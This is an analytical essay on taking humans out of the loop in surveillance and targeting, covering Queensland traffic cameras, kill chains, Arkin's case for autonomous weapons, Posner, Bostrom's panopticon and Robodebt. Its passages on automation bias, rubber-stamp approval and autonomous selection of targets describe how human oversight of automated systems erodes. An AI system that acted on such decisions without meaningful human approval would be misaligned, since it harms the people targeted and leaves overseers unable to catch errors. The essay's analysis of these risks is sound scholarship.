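# Removing humans from the loop in surveillance and military decisions

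## What it means to take a human out of the loop

Governments use software to identify drivers to fine, to rate arrested people by their risk of reoffending, and to propose buildings for airstrikes. In many of these systems, a person still reviews the output and decides whether to act on it. Taking the human out of the loop means letting the output take effect without that decision. Supporters expect this to make government faster and more accurate. Critics reply that human review catches errors and makes someone responsible for the decision, and some add that leaders are constrained when they need many people to carry out their orders.

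The phrase comes from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle in which a system measures something, acts, and measures again. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three origins of current usage, each with a different role for the human. In aviation the human prevents harm, in weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback from which a model learns. Arguments about surveillance and war are mainly about authorisation, though they often also involve the hope, familiar from aviation, that a human will catch errors.

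### In, on and out

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph passing drivers, and image-recognition software flags those who seem to be holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. A person then checks the possible offence. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), this check supports accuracy and fairness. A military example is a remotely operated drone whose operator chooses the target and decides whether to fire.

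A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Queensland scheme would work this way if the software sent out the fines while an official monitored them and could halt them. The Phalanx, a ship's gun for close defence that entered service in 1980, can also work this way, with a sailor watching who can hold its fire. Sari (2026) describes it as searching, tracking, firing and checking for a kill with no operator input during the engagement.

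A human is out of the loop when no person approves or monitors the individual decision. In surveillance, an example would be fines sent out with nobody watching, so that an official first sees a case when the driver appeals. For weapons, Reitinger's *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that, once a commander switches it on, selects and engages any moving object within a given area. The commander can also switch the gun off, which might seem to put a human on the loop, and Reitinger treats the difference between being on the loop and out of it as one of degree.

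A worse difficulty is that the answer depends on which step one counts as the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and launches the missile, which then flies to the area, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and steers into it. The pilot is in the loop if that means the decision to launch, but nobody is if it means the guidance to the target. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes from cases like this that the Pentagon should stop using these terms altogether. That seems too strong, because the terms remain usable as long as one says which decision they describe. In these disputes, it is nearly always the decision about a particular person or target.

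### From the camera to the fine

Surveillance that ends in a sanction has four steps: collect, flag, review and act. A police officer at the roadside does all four in a few seconds, watching the traffic, noticing a driver on the phone, looking again and writing the ticket. Queensland's transport department began using AI traffic cameras in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The steps there are now divided between machines and people. Cameras collect the images, software flags possible offences, and people review the flags before the state issues a fine.

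Seniors Discount Club's *AI image recognition technology used to detect traffic offences raises privacy concerns* reports the audit office's figures for 2024. The software made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million of them to an outside contractor for human review, which led to about 114,000 fines. So people no longer do any of the collecting or flagging, and they review only about one assessment in 77.

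In other cases, the same person reviews the system's output and acts on it. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme. No one else reviewed the score before they used it, so any checking had to be done by the officer making the decision.

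### From detection to the strike

An attack also begins with watching, but it has more steps: detect, identify, select, approve, strike. Armed forces divide the sequence differently. *What is the kill chain*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, where "fix" means establishing the exact position and "assess" means checking whether to strike again. Approval falls somewhere between "target" and "engage" but is not listed as a separate step. In DiNapoli's account, the American cycle for planned targets does make the commander's decision a separate step. For unplanned targets, US forces use a compressed sequence much like the Ukrainian one.

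People once carried out every step of a strike. An observer spotted the target, and coordinating the fire by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer. The Ukrainian ministry now has software that searches more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry says the software identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time and saves analysts up to 90 percent of their time on the imagery, but it does not explain how it arrived at either figure. Other algorithms rank the targets and help choose the weapon. The ministry insists that a human still makes the decision to engage. American commanders say the same about their own strikes, though Task & Purpose (2026), a military news site, describes AI's role in the rest of the process as fluid.

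The assurance leaves little for people to do. In 2020, for example, the US Army tested three tools, which DiNapoli describes. A ground station called TITAN compiles data from many sources, Prometheus uses the data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM pairs each target with a weapon. Together they cover detection, identification and selection, but none of them is an autonomous weapon system, which the Pentagon's directive defines as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. They are decision-support systems, which is software that recommends a person, place or action and formally leaves the decision to a human. Israel's Gospel, which proposes bombing targets to human analysts, is another.

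SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes autonomous weapons, which act only in the execution of a mission, from decision-support systems, which are used across many phases of targeting. It adds that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice, depending on how a force deploys them.

Surveillance and the use of force also overlap. A system that proposes targets may draw on intercepted communications and records of people's movements, so that a surveillance flag is used to identify someone for attack. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to be used in policing as well as in war (*A Hazard to Human Rights*, 2025).

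### How the human leaves

The simplest way to take a human out of the loop is to remove the approval step. When a Phalanx engages a target by itself, nobody approves the individual shot because its designers put no approval step between detection and firing.

A state can also have a human give a single approval that covers many cases. The commander who switches on the sentry gun has authorised every engagement that follows without having seen any of them. The Turkish outlet Anews notes that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Similarly, in surveillance, an official approves a watchlist or a setting once, and the software then applies it to everyone who walks past. People disagree on whether this still counts as a human decision. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only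 the initial order to be out of the loop. The American jurist James Baker argues that a human is always in the loop, since someone wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Baker is right that those people bear responsibility, but his definition would put a human in the loop of every system, so the term could no longer distinguish between systems.

A person can also keep their step in the process but lack the time or information to judge the decision. The US Army's C-RAM fires on incoming rockets and mortar rounds after an operator certifies the target. Operators have so little time that a former operator, whom DiNapoli quotes, describes the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's institutions, discusses cases of automation bias, in which a person accepts an output without enough checking,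 mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under this kind of influence. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must click through one request after another stop attending to what they approve.

The EDPS uses Durham as its example because officers there frequently followed HART's recommendation. Frequent agreement is weak evidence by itself, because an officer who carefully checked a good tool would also agree with it most of the time. Better evidence would be how often officers overruled HART when it was wrong.

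A rule that only requires a human in the loop forbids abolishing the human approval step, but a ministry might claim to meet it by giving one broad approval or by having an operator press a button every few seconds. DiNapoli likewise objects that the concept sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. Negotiators have proposed "meaningful human control" as a stricter legal standard, but they dispute what it requires.

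### Thresholds and errors

Many systems that flag people or objects first produce a score, such as how strongly a photograph resembles a driver with a phone. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the software raises a flag. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases, which are real offenders the software does not flag, but increases false alerts, which are flags on someone or something the system is not looking for. Raising it does the reverse. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors. Whoever chooses the threshold therefore makes part of the decision in every later case, usually without knowing any of the people concerned.

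Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the software and the threshold, and just as much on the base rate, which is the share of those screened who really are the people the system is meant to detect. Where the base rate is very low, a system that is seldom wrong about any one person can still produce mostly false alerts, because innocent people far outnumber the rest. The same program may have high precision on a short list of suspects and low precision in a railway station. In Queensland, about four in every hundred reviewed cases ended in a fine, but this is only a rough guide to the software's precision, since a reviewer may drop a real offence because the picture is poor.

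Human review in these systems can correct only false alerts, because reviewers see only what the software flags. Whether they reject false alerts reliably has to be tested by experiment, for instance with face recognition. They never see missed cases unless someone also samples what the software let through. In Queensland, more than 205 million assessments in 2024 never reached a human reviewer. This is tolerable for a traffic camera, and a treasury can refund a mistaken fine. In targeting, where the harm cannot be undone, a false alert may put a family home on a strike list and a missed case may leave a rocket launcher firing.

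### Accuracy and scale

Advocates of automation promise two benefits that are easy to confuse: accuracy, meaning fewer wrong decisions per case, and scale, meaning that each official can handle more cases.

Scale can increase while accuracy stays the same or falls. The 98.7 percent cut in Queensland's review load measures labour saved, not whether the fines are more often correct than those an officer would issue. According to press accounts that DiNapoli cites, Israel's forces often ran out of good targets in earlier wars, but with the Gospel, an AI system, they could produce new targets faster than they attacked them. Some of the reporting also questioned the quality of those targets.

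Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir program that can scan data for signs that civilians or civilian buildings are at risk. A targeting officer who used it only to check strikes already under consideration might make fewer mistakes without handling more targets.

Automation can lower the error rate and still increase the number of mistakes if the system also handles more cases. A system that halves the error rate but takes on ten times as many cases makes five times as many mistakes. More cases also leave less time to review each one. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) quotes an unnamed European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. A single officer approving them all, working around the clock, would have less than half a minute for each target. Adding officers would allow more time per target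 but would reduce the saving in staff.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of letting machines decide argue that once a machine does a task better or faster than people, requiring human approval adds expense and delay and sometimes leads to deaths. Supporters of human review argue that a person can catch errors the machine cannot detect, and that someone must be accountable for a decision to punish or kill. Others care less about the quality of each decision than about how many people a state needs to make it. They see the need for human staff as a structural limit, meaning a restraint that comes from cost or difficulty rather than law, and they fear what rulers would do without it.

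Five questions divide them, and evidence bears on all five:

- Does a person who checks a machine's identification make the result more accurate?
- How far has the cost of labour kept surveillance small?
- How much judgement goes into a human approval of a military target?
- Have soldiers and officials refused orders often enough to restrain those in command, and would machines ever refuse?
- Can anyone verify and enforce a rule that requires human control?

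## The case for letting machines decide

### Consistency and attention

The simplest argument for automation is that machines do not tire, panic or take revenge, as people do. An official who checks photographs of drivers all day gets bored, and probably looks harder at the first hundred than at the last. Software applies the same threshold to every picture. Human weaknesses are more serious in combat. Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a study of the Second World War which found that 98 percent of surviving troops suffered some psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) reports a US Army finding that troops who were stressed, angry or mourning colleagues were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians.

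This shows that machines are more consistent, but not that they are more accurate. Two tired officials will often make different mistakes, so one may catch the other's, while a thousand cameras running the same faulty program all miss the same things. To find out which approach is most accurate, researchers have to compare error rates on the same cases for software alone, people alone, and software with a person checking. They can do this for face recognition with photographs of people whose identity they already know, and London's police publish figures from live use. A fair comparison on a battlefield is much harder to arrange.

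### A robot that obeys the laws of war

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army has helped to fund, developed the point about emotion into an argument for autonomous weapon systems. He assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use robots in them. He argues that soldiers often break the laws of war and that training will not solve this, because combat itself pushes them to do it. A robot would not have the fear, anger and desire for revenge behind many violations. If engineers can also turn the law into limits that the robot applies before it fires, it could harm fewer civilians than a soldier in the same position. Arkin compares the robot with soldiers as they actually behave, so it would not need to be perfect.

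His main evidence about soldiers is the US Army Surgeon General's 2006 survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say they had mistreated noncombatants. People tend to understate their own misconduct, so the true rate of mistreatment may well have been higher.

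Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might do better:

- It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls.
- Its designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement.
- It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin names this as a likely factor in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.
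- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- It can watch the human soldiers around it and report their violations.

In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin goes further, arguing that there may be a moral duty to use robots if they come to obey the law better than soldiers. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, had described the use of precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative.

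Critics have long replied that a war without people would be a war without moral judgement, a view that The Fiscal Times' *Here's Why Robots Could Humanize War* (2014) sets beside Arkin's. Arkin claims only that the robot's conduct would comply with the law, so this objection does not address his claim. A narrower objection, that complying with the law itself requires judgement, does. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on fighters who are *hors de combat*, meaning that they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. They also forbid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. To apply these rules, a soldier has to work out what people are doing and why, and then weigh civilian harm against military advantage, though the two have no common unit.

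Arkin's own examples show where this becomes difficult. In one, a robot aircraft finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It holds its fire, and later attacks another tank in a more remote place. A programmer could write that rule today, provided the machine can recognise tanks and civilians. ASIS International also mentions his case of an important terrorist leader in a taxi outside a block of flats. Whether to attack depends on how important the man is, how sure anyone can be that he is in the taxi, who is driving it, and how many people are behind the nearest wall. Two military lawyers might disagree, so there may be no agreed answer to program.

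Arkin admits much of this. He expects success "not soon and not easily", and says that telling targets from civilians and recognising people who are *hors de combat* are among the unsolved problems. When he wrote, his laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He also expected robots to suit wars between states before they suited counterinsurgency. That leaves a gap in his case, because the survey of soldiers' misconduct comes from the American counterinsurgency in Iraq, the kind of war in which he thought robots would be hardest to use.

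The fair comparison is between an autonomous weapon and a remote operator with the same sensors, because several of Arkin's six advantages do not require a weapon that decides for itself. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger and can already wait before firing. Better sensors and faster analysis can go into a decision-support system, and an unarmed machine could report misconduct. Arkin answers that distance numbs the operator and that drone crews have also killed civilians wrongly, but the survey of troops on the ground does not measure this.

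Removing anger also would not prevent killings that commanders order in cold blood. Arkin's list of reasons why forces kill civilians includes revenge and recklessness, which a robot might lack, but also ethnic cleansing, punishment of a population and strategic advantage. He is right that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but a machine can carry out a massacre without sharing the motives of the person who ordered it.

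Arkin's conclusion would need support from figures comparing unlawful harm per engagement by autonomous weapons and by equally equipped human crews in the same kind of war. The trials would have to include confusing cases, such as surrendering soldiers and armed civilians. Without such figures, he has shown only that soldiers leave room for improvement, which is a reason to research autonomous weapons but not yet to deploy them.

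### Speed and severed links

The argument from speed is independent of Arkin's, because it applies even if people judge better than machines. A person with better judgment may still decide too late to stop a missile.

Missile defence is the clearest case. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. In that time the defenders must detect it, decide that it is hostile, aim, fire, and perhaps fire again. If ten missiles arrive together, a single operator has five seconds for each. The former C-RAM operator who described the job as pressing a button worked under this kind of pressure. Reitinger notes that a person monitors and reacts far less well than the machine, which limits how much a human on the loop can help.

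This is a good argument for a narrow class of weapons. A gun that shoots down rockets is aimed at objects and usually kills nobody. But the Vincennes crew mistook an airliner for an attacker, so a defence that fires without approval needs a reliable way to exclude passenger aircraft, such as firing only in a closed area or when no civilian aircraft are flying.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from artificial intelligence, names speed, cost and resistance to jamming as the main reasons for making weapons more autonomous. According to the survey, a person can control only one drone, while military planners want to use drones in large connected groups. If one operator had to approve every attack by a hundred drones, and each drone found a possible target every ten minutes, the operator would get a request every six seconds on average. The force could hire more operators, accept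 fewer attacks, or let the drones decide. Only the last option would maintain the number of attacks without the cost of more operators.

Operators control most drones by radio, so an enemy who jams the signal can prevent the operator from approving what the drone does. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes autonomy as a fail-safe that lets the drone finish its mission if the link is lost. It gives the example of TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer that sells a "Last Mile module". The company says the module keeps targeting precise when communication is lost or the target is moving.

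How much autonomy jamming justifies depends on when the link fails. If the operator has already selected a vehicle, the module only has to steer towards it, much as the AMRAAM missile steers towards the aircraft a pilot picked. A person has still chosen the target, although nobody can call off the attack if a school bus pulls up alongside. If the link fails before the operator has chosen anything, the designers have to decide whether the drone returns, crashes or looks for a target by itself. Jamming is therefore a strong reason for autonomous steering, but it supports autonomous selection only if a force cannot accept losing the mission.

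Jamming may also be easier to defeat than the argument assumes. Kharchenko, Grekhov and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, trained a program to switch a drone's radio between frequencies in a pattern that a jammer cannot predict. They claim that it completely neutralises one type of jammer, which guesses the next frequency from the present one, and that it keeps video and control commands flowing. But an enemy with enough power can flood all the frequencies at once, and unpredictable switching helps much less against that. The result therefore weakens, but does not refute, the premise that approval is impossible under jamming. It would help to know how often operators in a war like Ukraine's lose contact before selecting a target, and how often better radios would have prevented it.

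Militaries may also remove human approval because they fear that an adversary will do so first. Two armies that require a person to approve each strike might each prefer that both keep the rule. But if one army drops it in secret and gains ten seconds in every engagement, the other may lose before it finds out. Each therefore has a reason to drop the rule first, whatever it thinks of machine judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the result as a gradual erosion of human decision-making, and it cites a UN panel that reported in 2021 on autonomous drones attacking retreating forces in Libya. Arkin has warned that war is now faster than a person's ability to react, according to the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university. His 2014 slides for the NDIA, an American defence industry association, describe lethal autonomy as inevitable unless states prohibit it by treaty.

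The fear is reasonable only if human approval is what slows an army down. A force that needs an hour to find a target and ten seconds to approve the strike gains almost nothing by abolishing approval. Measured gains in targeting speed therefore support this argument only if they come from the approval step, and many could come from faster detection and analysis with a person still deciding. The race also depends on secrecy, because each army would have less reason to break its approval rule if it could check that the other had kept its own.

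### Posner on machines that read

An opinion article in The Washington Post said the US government collects 126 million intelligence intercepts a day and argued that people cannot keep up. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take more than 40,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Most supporters of automated surveillance defend it as more efficient. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued that using machines is also better for privacy.

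*Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005) argues that machine collection and processing of data cannot in themselves invade privacy. It appeared in December 2005, shortly after The New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had been tapping Americans' calls without warrants. Computers first search the data for names, addresses, phone numbers and other details that may have intelligence value. Posner argues that nobody learns anything about anyone at this stage, because a computer "is not a sentient being". In his view, the search also protects privacy by filtering out most of the material that intelligence officers would otherwise have to read.

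On this view, the Queensland cameras invade very little privacy, because reviewers never see the great majority of the pictures. Posner thinks privacy is first at risk during human review, the step that supporters of a human in the loop regard as a protection.

Posner still expected officers to review whatever the computer picked out. In another article, quoted in Young (2006), he wrote that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which limits such spying, would begin to restrict an officer at this step. He thought the law was too strict and that the only valid reason to forbid the review was the fear that officials would use the information to blackmail or intimidate political enemies. He considered this unlikely because American government had become "a sieve", in which no secret of public interest could last long.

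Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, replied the same day in a post now on TeachPrivacy. He pointed out that if only human observers can invade privacy, the government could put cameras in every home as long as only computers watched. This surveillance would still give the government enormous power, invite abuse and make people afraid to speak. He also doubted that anyone could limit the data's use to national security, since the term is vague and some people have argued that it covers drug trafficking. Posner himself had ruled in 2004 that releasing a medical record would invade a patient's privacy even with the identity removed. Solove found this hard to reconcile with the article, but the two can be consistent, because people would have read those records.

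The better reply is that surveillance can harm people even if no person reads their data. Suppose software scans bank transfers, scores each customer and freezes the accounts above a threshold, with no official involved. By Posner's test nobody's privacy has been invaded, yet a customer who cannot pay the rent clearly has grounds for complaint. Solove compares this situation to Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which a court pursues a man who never learns the charge. In a passage reprinted in Reason magazine, he argues that the NSA programmes are a problem even if they uncover nothing that people want to hide. According to an abstract of another article by Solove, the harm is powerlessness, because people have no meaningful part in how others collect and use their records.

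Posner's later *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* separates a pure interest in concealment from an instrumental one. A woman may be distressed to learn that a stranger abroad has seen secret photographs of her naked, even if nothing else came of it. If the stranger uses the photographs to blackmail her, she has a different and stronger grievance. The point about sentience addresses only the distress at being seen, not the use of information against someone, which an automated state could carry out on a very large scale.

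Even Solove, in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, calls the remaining case for data mining "formidable" in its best form. On this argument, a law-abiding person loses little if a computer or a few officials learn which numbers they dial, and preventing a terrorist attack is worth a great deal. Whether this is right depends on how much of the data people eventually read, how long agencies keep the rest, what decisions follow automatically, and how often officials have misused the data. Posner's confidence in leaks already looks weak on this last point, because the warrantless programme that prompted his article began after the attacks of September 2001 and the public did not hear of it for about four years.

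### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Posner wanted a wide search for terrorists, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a situation in which a state might have to watch everyone all the time. He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In the version that Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes, people could make them from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have removed these materials from the world or made people forget the method.

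Nobody knows whether some future discovery, perhaps in biology, will be like this. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become much better at controlling individuals and one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

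Bostrom (2019) then considers the possible defences. Threats of punishment don't deter people who want destruction whatever happens to them, and he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like that. Secrecy fails because others can rediscover the method, and controls on materials fail if the materials are widely available. That leaves what he calls preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it.

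He illustrates what this might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the sound and video in real time, classifying hand movements and nearby objects. When it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer may speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Other software and other people supervise the officers. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised feed, which goes to the authorities if at least ten want an investigation.

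In this scheme, machines do all the collecting and flagging, but a human still decides whether to intervene. Bostrom's argument therefore supports automating the steps before human approval so completely that a state could afford to watch everyone, but it does not support abolishing that approval.

He writes that if the scheme could run for about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion. He adds that savings on police, courts and prisons might exceed the cost. He does not show that $140 is achievable, and the cost depends heavily on the rate of false alerts. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day and each review took five minutes, about 80,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review the alerts for the entire planet.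 If it wrongly flagged everyone once a day, the scheme would need about 80 million officers.

Because real plotters are so rare, nearly everyone the same software flags would be innocent. If one person in a million is a plotter, there are about 7,700 worldwide. Even if the system caught all of them on a single day while raising one false alert per thousand people, only about one alert in a thousand would be correct. Bostrom accepts that frightened societies might tolerate poor precision. He expects that after losing a few cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

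If construction starts only once the danger is visible, it might be too late, because building the system would take years and a published discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. As a partial safeguard, he suggests designing the system to operate only if several independent bodies all give permission. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic.

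Bostrom claims only to have found one additional reason for governments to have mass surveillance powers, with a weight roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against them, so Futurism's *Big Brother* overstates his argument by presenting it as a suggestion that governments lean into mass surveillance. Anyone who wanted to act on the argument would need to estimate that probability and have evidence that software can tell the preparation of an attack from ordinary life. More modest measures, such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories and their suppliers, would need a less precise estimate and less evidence.

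Bostrom gives several reasons against total surveillance, including that it would help despots facing rebellion and majorities that want to suppress unpopular beliefs. In a note, he considers rulers willing to kill much of their own population. Today this would usually cause revolt and economic collapse, but a centralised AI police force could make revolt less likely, and robots could limit the economic damage by replacing the workers. He thinks the same technology might also give such rulers less reason to kill, since they would already be secure and rich.

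## The case for human review, and the charge that it is a formality

Even in Bostrom's imagined system of total surveillance, a person decides whether to send the police. Defenders of human review believe a reviewer does work that software cannot do alone. Critics reply that reviewers seldom do that work and that their presence mostly makes a system look safer than it is.

### What a reviewer adds

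Judges, police officers and social workers apply general policies to particular people. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the dilemma they face in having to treat everyone alike by following rules while also responding to each person's circumstances. Green doubts that people can reliably correct algorithms but accepts that many of these decisions need discretion.

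A human reviewer can consider facts that are missing from the data. A traffic camera may show a driver holding a phone without showing that she was calling an ambulance for her passenger. A programmer can write an exception for medical emergencies, but only for the kinds that somebody anticipated. Recent language models are less limited in this way because they can read a letter from the driver and respond to a circumstance nobody listed, but somebody still has to ask her what happened.

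The reviewer can also show mercy. An official who knows all the facts may waive a lawful fine because it would ruin the person who has to pay it. Software could apply a hardship exemption, but its designers would have to define hardship in advance. The discretion that allows mercy also lets officials favour some people and mistreat others, which is why, as Green notes, the public often wants rules to restrict it.

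People can contest a decision more easily if someone can explain it. A tribunal can ask an officer which facts she relied on and then test her answers. But officers sometimes invent their reasons afterwards, and a short published formula is easier to challenge than a hunch. This argument for human review is therefore strongest against software that is secret or too complex to explain.

A reviewer is also accountable for the result. An officer who could lose her job over a careless decision has a reason to be careful, but so does a manager who could lose his for choosing bad software.

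Human review also delays a decision. The delay matters most before an irreversible act, because new evidence may arrive or the person concerned may object. A timer could enforce the same delay, but it would achieve little unless someone used the time to look at the case again.

An agency can thus provide explanations, responsibility and delay without having a person review every case, but it is much harder to consider context and show mercy that way. The argument for individual review is strongest where circumstances vary too much for any rule to list them all.

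### Legal judgement and dignity in the use of force

The laws of war require anyone who plans an attack to make three judgements, all set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the ban on attacking civilians. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and in case of doubt the attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Detecting a rifle is therefore not enough to establish that the person carrying it is a lawful target, since a farmer may carry one to guard his sheep. An unarmed man on a rooftop may also be a lawful target if he is directing mortar fire by phone.

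The rule of proportionality bans civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the value of destroying a radio on its roof depends on what the commander plans to do that day. The test also concerns what the attacker could reasonably have expected before the attack, so a court has to examine someone's reasoning as well as the number of dead.

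Precaution requires the attacker to guard against mistakes by verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and giving a warning where circumstances permit. The attacker must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, so someone must be able to notice a change and act on it. With a missile that nobody can recall, the last chance to call off the attack is just before launch.

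None of these rules explicitly requires a person to make the judgement at the moment of firing. A commander could make all three judgements in advance for a gun that shoots down rockets over an empty stretch of sea. But in a town, children may come out of school into the street between the commander's decision and the shot. How much human review the law requires in practice therefore depends on where the weapon operates, for how long, and how quickly the scene can change.

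Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if machines made these judgements perfectly. They argue that killing a person is acceptable only if another person has recognised him as a human being and decided that he must die. A machine processes him as a pattern in sensor data, and he has nobody to plead with. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) warns of eroding accountability, and the director of Stop Killer Robots speaks of a threat to human dignity. Green reports a milder reaction in civilian life, where people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

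A common reply to the dignity objection is that a gunner who shells a set of coordinates does not consider his victims as individuals either, so the objection would condemn much of ordinary warfare. Defenders can answer that the gunner at least chose that attack, or they can accept that shelling has the same fault. The harder question is whether saving lives can ever justify violating dignity. Someone who regards dignity as an absolute limit would reject an autonomous weapon however accurate it was, even if it killed half as many civilians as human crews did.

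### Robodebt

In its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government removed officials' checks from a decision about money. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme heard 115 witnesses, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits, had for years compared the income that recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch only opened an inquiry. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if they still could not explain the difference, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. DHS could claim a debt only after these checks.

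In 2015 the government adopted a plan to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, the officers would have needed 43 years. DHS instead had a computer system compare the two sets of figures and told recipients to explain any difference online. If they did not, or if they agreed with the employer's figure, the system calculated a debt. To save money, DHS left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

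The system's central error was calculating debts by income averaging. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. But the tax data gave only a total for a longer period, often the whole year, which the system divided evenly between the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully declaring no income. Her earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits, and would claim back money she was entitled to.

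Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage throughout the period. Officers had occasionally used it before, often after the recipient agreed that it matched their real income. But many recipients had no steady wage. According to Austaxpolicy, more than 90 percent of those whose income varied had periods when it was over A$100 a fortnight above or below their average.

Under the new procedure, recipients had to correct the error themselves, and many could not. Some had moved house and never saw the letter. DHS had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but it now asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. Others logged on and confirmed their annual total without knowing that DHS would use it to claim a debt.

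In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission inferred from the pilot that 60 percent of reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts at full scale. By late January 2017, DHS had claimed averaged debts from 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had put through the online system.

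*Accountability and justice*, the report of an earlier inquiry, estimates that about 433,000 people received illegitimate debts. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. It had charged many people a 10 percent penalty and sent debt collectors after those who did not respond. The Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after DHS claimed debts from them. These deaths may have led officials to review the individual cases, but not the scheme.

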